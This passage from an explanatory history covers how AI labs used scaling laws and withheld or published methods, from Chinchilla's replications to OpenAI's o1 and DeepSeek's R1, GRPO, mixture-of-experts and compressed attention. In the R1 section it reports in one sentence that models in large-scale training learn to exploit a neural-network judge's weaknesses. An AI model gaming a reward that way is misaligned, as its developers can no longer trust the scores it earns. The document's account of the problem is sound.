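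Google had enough chips to check DeepMind's result itself. The *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (Anil, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes fixed-compute experiments using up to 10²² FLOP, about three times the most DeepMind had used in the same kind of test. Google concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. Besiroglu and colleagues count this among the replications of DeepMind's finding, and DeepSeek reached a broadly similar answer in its 2024 scaling study.

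Google reported that the largest PaLM 2 model was much smaller than the largest PaLM but used more training compute, which is the change DeepMind had recommended. Google did not publish the parameter count or the number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot calculate the ratio of tokens to parameters. It is also doubtful whether Google counts as a rival here, since DeepMind had the same parent company and could have passed on the result without a paper. The parent company merged DeepMind with Google's main AI laboratory a month before the PaLM 2 report came out.

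### Meta trains small models for longer

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The largest model stayed close to DeepMind's rule, with nearly as many parameters as Chinchilla and the same 1.4 trillion training tokens. Meta trained the smallest on a trillion tokens, about seven times as many as the rule recommended for a model that size.

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) explains why Meta trained on more data than DeepMind's rule recommended. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind had left out the cost of running a model after training. Their rule recommended 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, but Meta found that its 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

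Epoch's corrected formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute this extra training takes and when running a smaller model saves enough compute to make up for it. The table compares two of Meta's small models with the compute-optimal models with the same predicted loss.

| | LLaMA, smallest model (2023) | Llama 3, smallest model (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 8 billion |
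| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Compute-optimal model with the same loss | 15 billion parameters, 0.3 trillion tokens | 34 billion parameters, 0.6 trillion tokens |
| Training compute compared with that model | 1.4 times | 5.5 times |
| Compute per token in use compared with that model | 44% | 24% |
| Tokens in use before the extra training pays for itself | 0.7 trillion | 11 trillion |

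For the first LLaMA, Meta used 40 per cent more compute in training to get a model that needed less than half as much to run. The figures for Llama 3 are much less certain. DeepMind trained its test models on at most 500 billion tokens, so the calculation extends DeepMind's formula to 30 times as much text. Meta also filtered its text differently, and better text can lower the loss in ways the formula doesn't capture.

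Anyone with access to LLaMA's parameters could run the models on their own chips, so users paid most of the running costs. Overtraining moved part of the cost from users to Meta. It also let more people use the models, because smaller models fit on cheaper hardware. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single GPU. Researchers without a large budget therefore benefited from DeepMind's result without training anything themselves.

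Other developers noticed the change quickly. In May 2023, three months after Meta released LLaMA, speakers from Bloomberg told their audience that Meta had suggested training models for several times as long as Chinchilla's rule implied, to make them cheaper to run.

Meta kept using scaling laws to plan its largest models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta ran its own experiments at fixed compute budgets and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 120 times GPT-3's compute. Meta used DeepMind's method but measured new constants on its own data. It estimated that the optimal model would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, about twice the ratio that Cerebras had copied. Meta then trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. It deliberately trained the smaller Llama 3 models on far more tokens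 per parameter than was compute-optimal.

### The ratio before and after

The table below groups models by whether their developers chose the model's size before or after DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper. BLOOM and PaLM are in the earlier group because their sizes were chosen before the paper, although both models came out after it.

| Model | Developer | Size settled | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
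|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Before | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | Before | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | Before | 20 billion | 472 billion | 24 |
| PaLM | Google | Before | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Before | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | Before | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 |
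| BloombergGPT | Bloomberg | After | 50.6 billion | 569 billion | 11 |
| Cerebras-GPT, largest | Cerebras | After | 13 billion | 257 billion | 20 |
| LLaMA, smallest | Meta | After | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 149 |
| LLaMA, largest | Meta | After | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 2, largest | Meta | After | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3, smallest | Meta | After | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
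| Llama 3, largest | Meta | After | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

Meta offers the best comparison because it trained large models both before and after the Chinchilla paper. Its largest model went from 1.7 tokens per parameter (OPT-175B) to 22 (LLaMA-65B) in less than a year, and its researchers named the Chinchilla paper as an inspiration. However, OPT-175B was a deliberate copy of GPT-3, so its ratio reflects OpenAI's choice more than Meta's.

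A high ratio of training tokens to parameters does not by itself show that a developer used DeepMind's paper. A month before the paper appeared, EleutherAI had reached 24 tokens per parameter with GPT-NeoX because it lacked the chips for a bigger model. The smallest BLOOM model reached 610 tokens per parameter because its developers followed a convention that did not depend on model size. The evidence that Bloomberg, Cerebras and Meta used the result is that each explained its choice in its own paper.

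The new rule also made text scarcer relative to compute. *chinchilla's wild implications*, a popular blog post by a writer known as nostalgebraist, used numbers from DeepMind's faulty formula to warn that developers might run out of data for larger models. BigScience and Bloomberg had already run into this limit. In a 2022 podcast interview, The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, Caballero, a master's student at the Mila institute in Montreal, passed on an estimate he attributed to Jared Kaplan. It held that the most capable organisation might collect between 500 billion tokens, the pessimistic figure, and 10 trillion, the optimistic one. At 20 tokens per parameter, the lower figure is enough for a model with only 25 billion parameters. Meta had exceeded the higher figure by 2024, so the shortage affected developers with specialised or multilingual needs well before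 it stopped the largest companies.

### Whether the leading laboratories already knew

OpenAI is missing from the right-hand side of this comparison because it has never published GPT-4's size. Some observers believe it had found the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. Their main evidence is an online question-and-answer session that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held in September 2021 for about 250 people, mostly from LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI risk. The Decoder reported that Altman said GPT-4 probably wouldn't be much larger than GPT-3 but would need far more compute. He added that people would be surprised how much more powerful AI could become without extra parameters.

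Kaplan's rule would have divided the budget differently. With ten times GPT-3's compute, it would call for a model 5.4 times as large, or about 940 billion parameters. If OpenAI instead kept the model at 175 billion parameters and used the extra compute to train on more text, it would train on 3 trillion tokens, or 17 per parameter. That is close to the ratio in DeepMind's paper, which came out six months after Altman spoke.

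However, the source is poor. Nobody recorded the session, and the account relies on notes that one participant posted and later removed at Altman's request. Another participant objected that the notes omitted the questions, compressed long answers and poorly reflected what Altman had emphasised. That objection was to the notes as a whole and does not show that the remark about GPT-4 was wrong. But according to the same notes, Altman described GPT-4 as a text-only model. The version OpenAI announced in March 2023 also accepted images, so either the notes were mistaken or the plan changed.

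Even if the quotation is accurate, other explanations are possible. Altman expected the progress to come mainly from better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning. A company that sells access to its models also has a commercial reason to keep them small, whether or not it knows how to divide a training budget. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, five months after the Chinchilla paper, so it may still have adjusted its plans in response.

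Caballero also cited Altman's remark. He said someone in EleutherAI's online chat had pointed out that Altman "already said this like six months ago" without putting it in a paper. Caballero took a similar model size with much more compute to mean a longer training run on more data. His account rests on the same session, so it is not independent evidence.

He also said that people he would not name had told him Google had language models far larger than GPT-3 that it kept out of its papers. He believed DeepMind had finished training both Gopher and Chinchilla a year before it published them. DeepMind's own date for Gopher supports this, but he gave no source for Chinchilla. His knowledge of such delays was patchy. He thought OpenAI had published GPT-3 soon after training it, but when the interviewer asked how he knew, he admitted that he didn't.

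The rumour about Google's larger models, if true, suggests that Google did not know the result, because a laboratory that had privately learned to train smaller models for longer would have had little reason to build models far larger than GPT-3.

One reader of nostalgebraist's post went further than Caballero and wrote that, as far as they understood, all the major AI labs had already worked out the Chinchilla results. The reader gave no evidence.

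Several leading developers probably did not know Chinchilla's findings before the paper came out. Google announced PaLM within days of the paper, having trained it on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. By DeepMind's calculation, PaLM had nearly four times as many parameters as its compute budget justified. Google is unlikely to have wasted so much of its most expensive known training run on purpose. Microsoft and Nvidia, also among the best-equipped developers, had used even fewer tokens per parameter in 2021, and Meta had copied GPT-3's ratio a few months before the paper.

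This reasoning only covers what the companies knew when they set their plans. Google could have discovered the problem halfway through training PaLM, when it was too late to change the model's size. Even so, the only specific sign that any large laboratory knew earlier concerns OpenAI, and it comes from disputed notes.

### Who gained from the correction

If OpenAI had found the Chinchilla result by 2021, DeepMind's paper removed an advantage that OpenAI held over its competitors. Google, Meta and companies that had never trained a large model could then divide their compute between model size and training data as well as OpenAI did. The compute they saved would have narrowed OpenAI's lead, but the effect would have been small compared with the differences in what companies could spend.

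If OpenAI had not already found the Chinchilla rule itself, DeepMind's publication corrected the training of its strongest rival along with that of other developers. OpenAI could apply the rule to a larger budget than Bloomberg or BigScience had, and the saving grows with the budget. Followers would then have built better systems without necessarily getting closer to the leading developers, as in the model by Pilz and colleagues in which everyone receives an advance at once.

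BigScience's experience suggests that the Chinchilla paper had a large effect on newcomers, whatever OpenAI already knew. BigScience had a million hours of chip time and researchers from many institutions, but its own scaling experiments reproduced Kaplan's mistake. The team later explained that it had not adjusted for the learning-rate schedule. This was DeepMind's diagnosis at the time, though Porian's group has since found that other faults mattered more. A group like BigScience could have hired someone who knew better, since several of the paper's researchers later left DeepMind for other companies. But for an organisation without such contacts, the paper was the obvious way to learn that its model was too large.

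## Results announced without methods, 2023–2025

Until 2022, competitors could look up the parameter and training token counts of most leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's PaLM, and calculate the training compute from them. OpenAI gave neither count when it announced GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024 it announced a new way to improve models, which was to train them to reason at length before they answer, but it didn't explain how to do this. About four months later, two Chinese companies reported similar scores. This is the clearest case of what competitors could do when they knew a result but not the method.

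### The GPT-4 report

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI attributed these omissions to the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. The report disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token, and that OpenAI had then tuned it with human feedback, none of which would have surprised a competitor.

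OpenAI did publish a scaling result. A run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat with different settings, so the company wanted to know in advance how it would turn out. Its researchers trained smaller models in the same way, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

loss = a × Cᵇ + c,

the form that Cortes and colleagues had used in 1993, with compute in place of training examples. They made their prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any results from it, and it closely matched the final loss. They measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data.

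The researchers also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises. Results on a single exercise are erratic, and a larger model may even do worse on it than a smaller one. The team therefore set aside the 15 hardest exercises, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to show. They were almost as accurate for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

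Sam Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so a run with a ten-thousandth of its compute would have cost something over $10,000. A rival that could forecast as well as OpenAI could therefore test its plans cheaply before committing to the full run. But OpenAI did not publish the values of the constants a, b and c, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It also attributed the accuracy of its forecasts to training infrastructure and optimisation methods that it did not describe.

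Some outsiders tried to work backwards from the charts. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) assumed that GPT-4 followed Kaplan's scaling laws and calculated that it would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens, some 60 times the text available for GPT-3. Its alternative guess was a mixture of experts with about 1.1 trillion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. The two estimates of the training data differ by a factor of 14, and readers cannot tell from a chart without units which is closer. Leaked figures circulated later, but OpenAI has not confirmed them.

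### Google and DeepMind hold papers back

Google became more secretive at about the same time. In May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told his staff in February to share papers only after the work had become a product. He reportedly said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. PaLM 2 was already a product when Google described it in May, but the company still withheld its size, so a launch did not guarantee full disclosure either.

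DeepMind had also tightened its publication rules, the Financial Times reported on 1 April 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one current researcher from the article: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built all its GPT models on it.

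ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad. These accounts are all based on the same newspaper article and its unnamed sources, so they do not corroborate one another.

A six-month embargo is shorter than the year for which DeepMind kept Gopher to itself. The effect of such an embargo depends on how quickly rivals can match the result without the paper. Rivals who need longer than six months lose time but still benefit when the paper comes out. If they need only four months, as they did with OpenAI's reasoning model, the paper comes out too late to help them.

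Google also became slower to document its products. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it published no model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, so the delay affected both competitors and people who wanted to check the model's safety.

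### What a laboratory gains and loses by publishing

Companies in other industries have faced the same choice for decades. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, studied 800,000 scientific papers that American companies published between 1980 and 2015. They counted citations in a company's own patents as internal use and citations in a competitor's patents as spillovers to a rival. Companies published more when they were likely to use the science themselves and less when rivals were likely to use it. A company's research also added less to its market value when rivals used it.

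Arora and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of two competing companies, only one of which does research. That company's value is

V = Π(d₀, d₁) − φ(r) × d₀ − γ × r.

Here Π is the company's profit from the product market, d₀ its own innovation, d₁ its rival's innovation, r the amount of research it does and γ the cost of each unit of research. The cost of each unit of its own innovation, φ(r), falls as it does more research. But the research also makes innovation cheaper for the rival, which then normally innovates more, reducing the company's profit. The company should add research until the saving on its own innovation from one more unit, minus the profit the company loses to the rival, equals γ. The more easily the rival can use the research, the sooner the company reaches that point. But if each company also adjusts its innovation in response to the other's, the model no longer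 determines whether the company does less research, though the rival's use still lowers the value of the research to the company.

Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto was one of the most inventive corporate laboratories of the 1970s. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com all benefited from discoveries that Xerox failed to sell. Xerox still earned back its investment for a time, because the laser printer was close to its main business.

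The study's results fit what Google and OpenAI did after 2022, but the results are associations, and Arora and colleagues do not claim that rivals' use causes companies to cut research. The sample consists of manufacturers and ends in 2015. Because the study measures research by published papers, a company that does less research looks the same in its data as one that does as much but publishes less. OpenAI and Google appear to be the second kind. The two-company model also leaves out the option of keeping a method private, which lets a laboratory use the method in its own products without lowering its rivals' costs, as long as nobody else finds it.

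Secrecy also has drawbacks. Economists cited by Arora and colleagues have proposed that research helps a company understand science done elsewhere, attract skilled scientists, and improve its reputation with investors, customers and regulators. Researchers often want public credit because it helps them find their next job. But a company can give credit without revealing its methods, as OpenAI did when it listed the contributions of GPT-4's developers in the same report that withheld the model's size.

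Companies find it harder to gain credibility without publishing, especially if they have few established customers. DeepSeek submitted the paper on its reasoning model R1 to Nature, which published it in September 2025. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" and let others verify and improve the algorithms. OpenAI depended less on publishing for credibility, because customers could judge its models by using them. A leader also has more to lose by publishing than a follower, whose rivals may already know most of what it would reveal.

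Safety can be an argument for publishing methods or for withholding them. Publishing a method helps careless developers as well as careful ones, which was presumably part of OpenAI's reasoning when it withheld GPT-4's methods. But Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed DeepSeek's paper, argued that it is very hard to judge whether a system poses risks when its developer shares little of the process. To address this, OpenAI promised further technical details to selected outside advisers. That might satisfy an auditor, but independent researchers would still not have the details.

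### What o1 revealed

OpenAI announced the reasoning model o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes a chain of thought, a long series of intermediate steps in which it can correct mistakes and try other approaches. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a reward based on how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward.

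Two charts showed o1's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest of 15 questions for strong high-school students, rising with compute. One varied the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and the other varied the compute the finished model used on each answer. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis, and each doubling brought a roughly constant gain, much as in Kaplan's curves. Developers therefore had two more ways to improve performance, besides using a larger model and more text.

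On the 2024 exam, o1 answered 74 per cent of the questions correctly in a single attempt, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83 per cent, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 per cent. Customers could not check these figures directly at first, because OpenAI had released only an early version, o1-preview, which scored 45 per cent.

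Kaplan's team had published exponents, constants and training settings. When OpenAI announced o1, it did not disclose the amounts of compute, the reinforcement-learning algorithm, the source of the training problems, how it decided which answers to reward, or the size of the starting model. It said that the limits on scaling this approach differ substantially from those on ordinary training, but did not say what they are.

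With so little information, readers interpreted the charts differently. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge took the first chart to show ordinary training on more data, although OpenAI had labelled it as reinforcement learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* gave a better reading: OpenAI had applied "let's think step by step", a known prompting trick, during both training and use. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, inferred that o1 searches through possible solutions within its chain of thought, without a separate search program. Rivals trying to copy o1 needed to know this, because building a separate search program would have been a very different task.

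OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience, and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. Competitors could have trained their own models to imitate the hidden text.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, along with its training method and parameters, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account. The team first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3's base model, without training it on worked examples of reasoning.

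Fixed rules determined the reward. A program compared the answer to a mathematical problem with the known solution, or ran the model's code against tests. The model was also rewarded for putting its reasoning and its answer between the correct markers. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge these tasks, because it had found that models in large-scale training learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses.

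The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns these rewards into changes to the model. The model writes several answers to each question, 16 in this case, and the algorithm calculates for each one

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question changes the model more than a routine success. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them.

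Training then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. A limit reduces the effect of any answer whose probability has already shifted a long way. A small penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. In the first reinforcement-learning stage for R1 itself, DeepSeek set the limit at 10 and reported that a lower value can make the model worse, while a higher one may make training unstable. Without the paper, a competitor would have had to find this out by trial and error.

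The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. That model is usually about as large as the one being trained. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question, which saves a great deal of memory and computation.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The chains of thought grew longer during training, although nobody had given the model examples of long reasoning. Some of that growth came after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens and both length and accuracy jumped.

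R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To build R1, a more usable model, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later revisions cover R1, reports that the second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples.

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Answers to open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
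|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 83.3% | 92.3% |

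The extra stages raised R1's AIME score only two points above R1-Zero's. They mostly made R1 better at following instructions and answering ordinary requests. A rival that wanted only to match o1 at mathematics could have stopped after the simplest stage.

### Four months

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. Like R1, it was trained using reinforcement learning, with long chains of thought and without a second model to estimate the value of unfinished answers. Moonshot also didn't use a program that searches through possible solutions or a judge that scores individual steps, two techniques that a team guessing at o1's workings might have tried.

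| Test | o1 (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Kimi k1.5 (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 74.4% | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| MATH: competition problems | 94.8% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Codeforces: programming contests, percentile among humans | 89th | 96th | 94th |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 77.3% | 71.5% | – |

Each company ran the tests and reported the figures itself, so small differences mean little. On AIME, the differences amount to less than one question out of 15. R1 was clearly behind on the science test, but both companies had reached roughly the level that OpenAI had announced about four months earlier.

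Rivals took much longer to match GPT-3 than to match o1. AI21 needed about 15 months, even though it could copy OpenAI's published settings. DeepMind finished Gopher 7 months after GPT-3 but didn't announce it until 12 months later. From announcement to announcement, o1's rivals were nearly four times as fast as AI21, although they had far less information about the method.

The difference in cost explains part of this. DeepSeek spent the equivalent of $294,000 training R1, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and GPT-3's rivals had to train their models from scratch. By 2024 a company that already had a good base model could add reasoning for a small fraction of what the base model had cost. So although OpenAI did not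 disclose o1's methods, its competitors did not face the compute costs that had slowed GPT-3's imitators.

Four months is also a minimum for how far DeepSeek and Moonshot were behind, because OpenAI did not disclose when it first had a model as good as o1. According to Cottier, OpenAI probably finished GPT-3 seven months before publishing the paper. If it waited as long with o1, the real lag was closer to a year. The figure also describes only the quickest followers, since a company that tried to copy o1 and failed had no result to publish.

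### Was the announcement enough?

OpenAI named reinforcement learning and chains of thought as the main ingredients of o1 and showed that more compute kept improving the results. Competitors therefore knew which approach to try and had a reason to keep paying for longer training runs, though they had to work out the rewards, the algorithm and the settings themselves. The speed of DeepSeek and Moonshot seems to confirm Norbert Wiener's view that knowing a problem has an answer is half the work of solving it, although OpenAI had disclosed more than o1's existence.

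DeepSeek had part of the solution before OpenAI announced o1. Its researchers had introduced GRPO seven months earlier, in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. According to the list of contributions in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper in Nature, Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo then showed that rewarding only the final result makes long chains of thought appear. This last step was the most important, but its timing is less clear. R1-Zero started from the DeepSeek-V3 base model, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, so the main training run probably came after o1, though smaller experiments may have preceded that run.

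Competitors could also draw on older papers. Lecture slides from Stanford's 2026 reinforcement learning course, CS224R, trace o1's published forerunners. Google researchers showed in 2022 that including examples of step-by-step reasoning in a prompt improves a model's answers. The same year, Google's Minerva model went from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent on the MATH test when its developers took the most common answer from many attempts, though the benefit levelled off before 100 attempts. GRPO is a simplified version of proximal policy optimization, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. Some of what OpenAI's rivals used in 2024 therefore came from OpenAI's own papers, written when it was more open.

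Yet these papers had been available to everyone, and Moonshot's researchers thought no published work on reinforcement learning for language models had produced competitive results. This is good evidence that o1 changed what other developers thought worth trying, as GPT-3 had at DeepMind and Google.

The remaining possibility is that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected this. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told peer reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. In an appendix to the longer version, the researchers write that the base model's data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.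 DeepSeek maintains that it did not add such material on purpose.

DeepSeek has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can verify its rebuttal. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. Tunstall said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggest the method is good enough without copied examples. R1-Zero's result supports his view, because the model was given no worked examples during reinforcement learning and still reached 77.9 per cent on AIME. OpenAI had also hidden o1's raw reasoning, so there was little of it on the web for a base model to learn from. Answers from OpenAI's earlier models may well have made the base model a better starting point, but they can't account for most of the rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

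## What DeepSeek published about efficient training, 2024–2026

DeepSeek could train R1 cheaply because it started from DeepSeek-V3, a base model that the company says cost less than $6 million to train. In a series of papers beginning in January 2024, DeepSeek explained how it kept the cost low. The papers also show how much the company relied on research that American and British laboratories had published.

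### Measuring size by compute per token

*DeepSeek LLM* (2024), the paper on the company's first large models, repeated DeepMind's fixed-budget experiment at eight budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. As Mohanty (2025) explains in *The DeepSeek Series*, DeepSeek measured a model's size by the compute it uses on each token (M), leaving out the embeddings, instead of by its parameters. The budget is then simply

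C = M × D.

For a transformer with n layers of width d that reads passages of l tokens,

M = 72 × n × d² + 12 × n × d × l.

The first term is the usual six operations per parameter, since a layer has about 12 × d² parameters. The second is the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D leaves out. The second term divided by the first is l / (6 × d). With passages of 4,096 tokens (l), the second term is 8 per cent of the first for a model 8,192 numbers wide (d), but 67 per cent for one 1,024 wide. Counting only parameters therefore underestimates compute by a much larger proportion for small models than for large ones, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

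DeepSeek found that

M grows as C^0.524, and D grows as C^0.476.

With ten times the compute, a developer should use 3.3 times as much compute per token and 3.0 times as many tokens, which is close to DeepMind's equal growth. But the exponents changed with the training text:

| Training text | Exponent for model size (M) | Exponent for tokens (D) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's earlier collection | 0.450 | 0.550 |
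| DeepSeek's improved collection | 0.524 | 0.476 |
| OpenWebText2, a public collection | 0.578 | 0.422 |

DeepSeek considered the first collection the worst and the last the best, and concluded that better text justifies a larger model. Mohanty's intuition is that each token of good text holds more to learn, so adding parameters keeps helping for longer. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be 22 times as large according to the first row and 54 times as large according to the last. The evidence is thin, because it comes from three collections whose quality DeepSeek judged for itself. Text quality also can't explain the disagreement between OpenAI and DeepMind, since Porian's team later reproduced both results on the same text. Still, a rival that copies another company's ratio of tokens to parameters may divide its compute poorly for its own data.

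### Many small experts

DeepSeek saved the most computation by using a mixture of experts. In this design, each layer contains several blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or two of them. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses in earlier versions. With only 8 or 16 experts, each one has to learn many unrelated things, and several learn the same common knowledge.

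DeepSeek split each expert in its mixture-of-experts model into four smaller ones and used four times as many for each token, which left the amount of computation unchanged. Choosing eight of 64 small experts allows about 4.4 billion combinations, compared with 120 when choosing two of 16 full-size ones. DeepSeek also had one expert process every token, to hold common knowledge. When it switched that expert off in the finished model and used one more of the others instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414.

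The team trained small models on the same 100 billion tokens to compare its design with a dense model and with GShard, Google's mixture-of-experts architecture.

| Design | Compute per 2,000 tokens (trillion FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GShard | 4.3 | 1.867 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times as large | 5.8 | 1.808 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 4.3 | 1.808 |
| Dense model | 24.6 | 1.806 |

DeepSeek's design used 5.7 times less compute than the dense model for nearly the same loss. Google's published design already provided most of that saving, using 4.2 times less compute than the dense model. DeepSeek's changes reduced compute by a further factor of about 1.35.

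At a larger scale, Dai and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and compared it with DeepSeek's dense model of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the same text. The mixture-of-experts model used 41 per cent as much compute per token and did about as well overall. It was better at trivia (65 per cent against 60) but worse on the multiple-choice exams of MMLU (45 against 48). It also needs more memory, because a chip has to hold all the experts even though each token uses only a few.

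### Compressing the attention memory

While a transformer generates text, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek-V2, released in 2024, introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one short list per token instead, from which the model can recover both the key and the value.

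Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, give formulas for the size of the cache. With V3's settings of 128 attention heads, 128 numbers per head and 61 layers, each token requires

- standard attention: 2 × 128 × 128 × 61 ≈ 2 million numbers,
- MLA: (512 + 64) × 61 = 35,136 numbers.

The 512 numbers are the compressed list, and the other 64 record the token's position. MLA reduces storage by a factor of 57. At two bytes per number, the stored data for a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes instead of 512 gigabytes.

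That comparison overstates MLA's advantage, because most developers had already reduced the cache by letting several heads share keys and values, a method from Google. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper, makes a fairer comparison with the largest Llama 3.1 model, which uses Google's method. That model needs about 516 kilobytes of cache per token, while V3 needs 70, about a seventh as much.

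DeepSeek reported that MLA also gave better results than standard attention, which is surprising for a method that discards information. Wang and Kantarcioglu suspect that the gain came from handling positions separately, but DeepSeek published no experiment that isolates that effect.

### Training V3 in 8 bits

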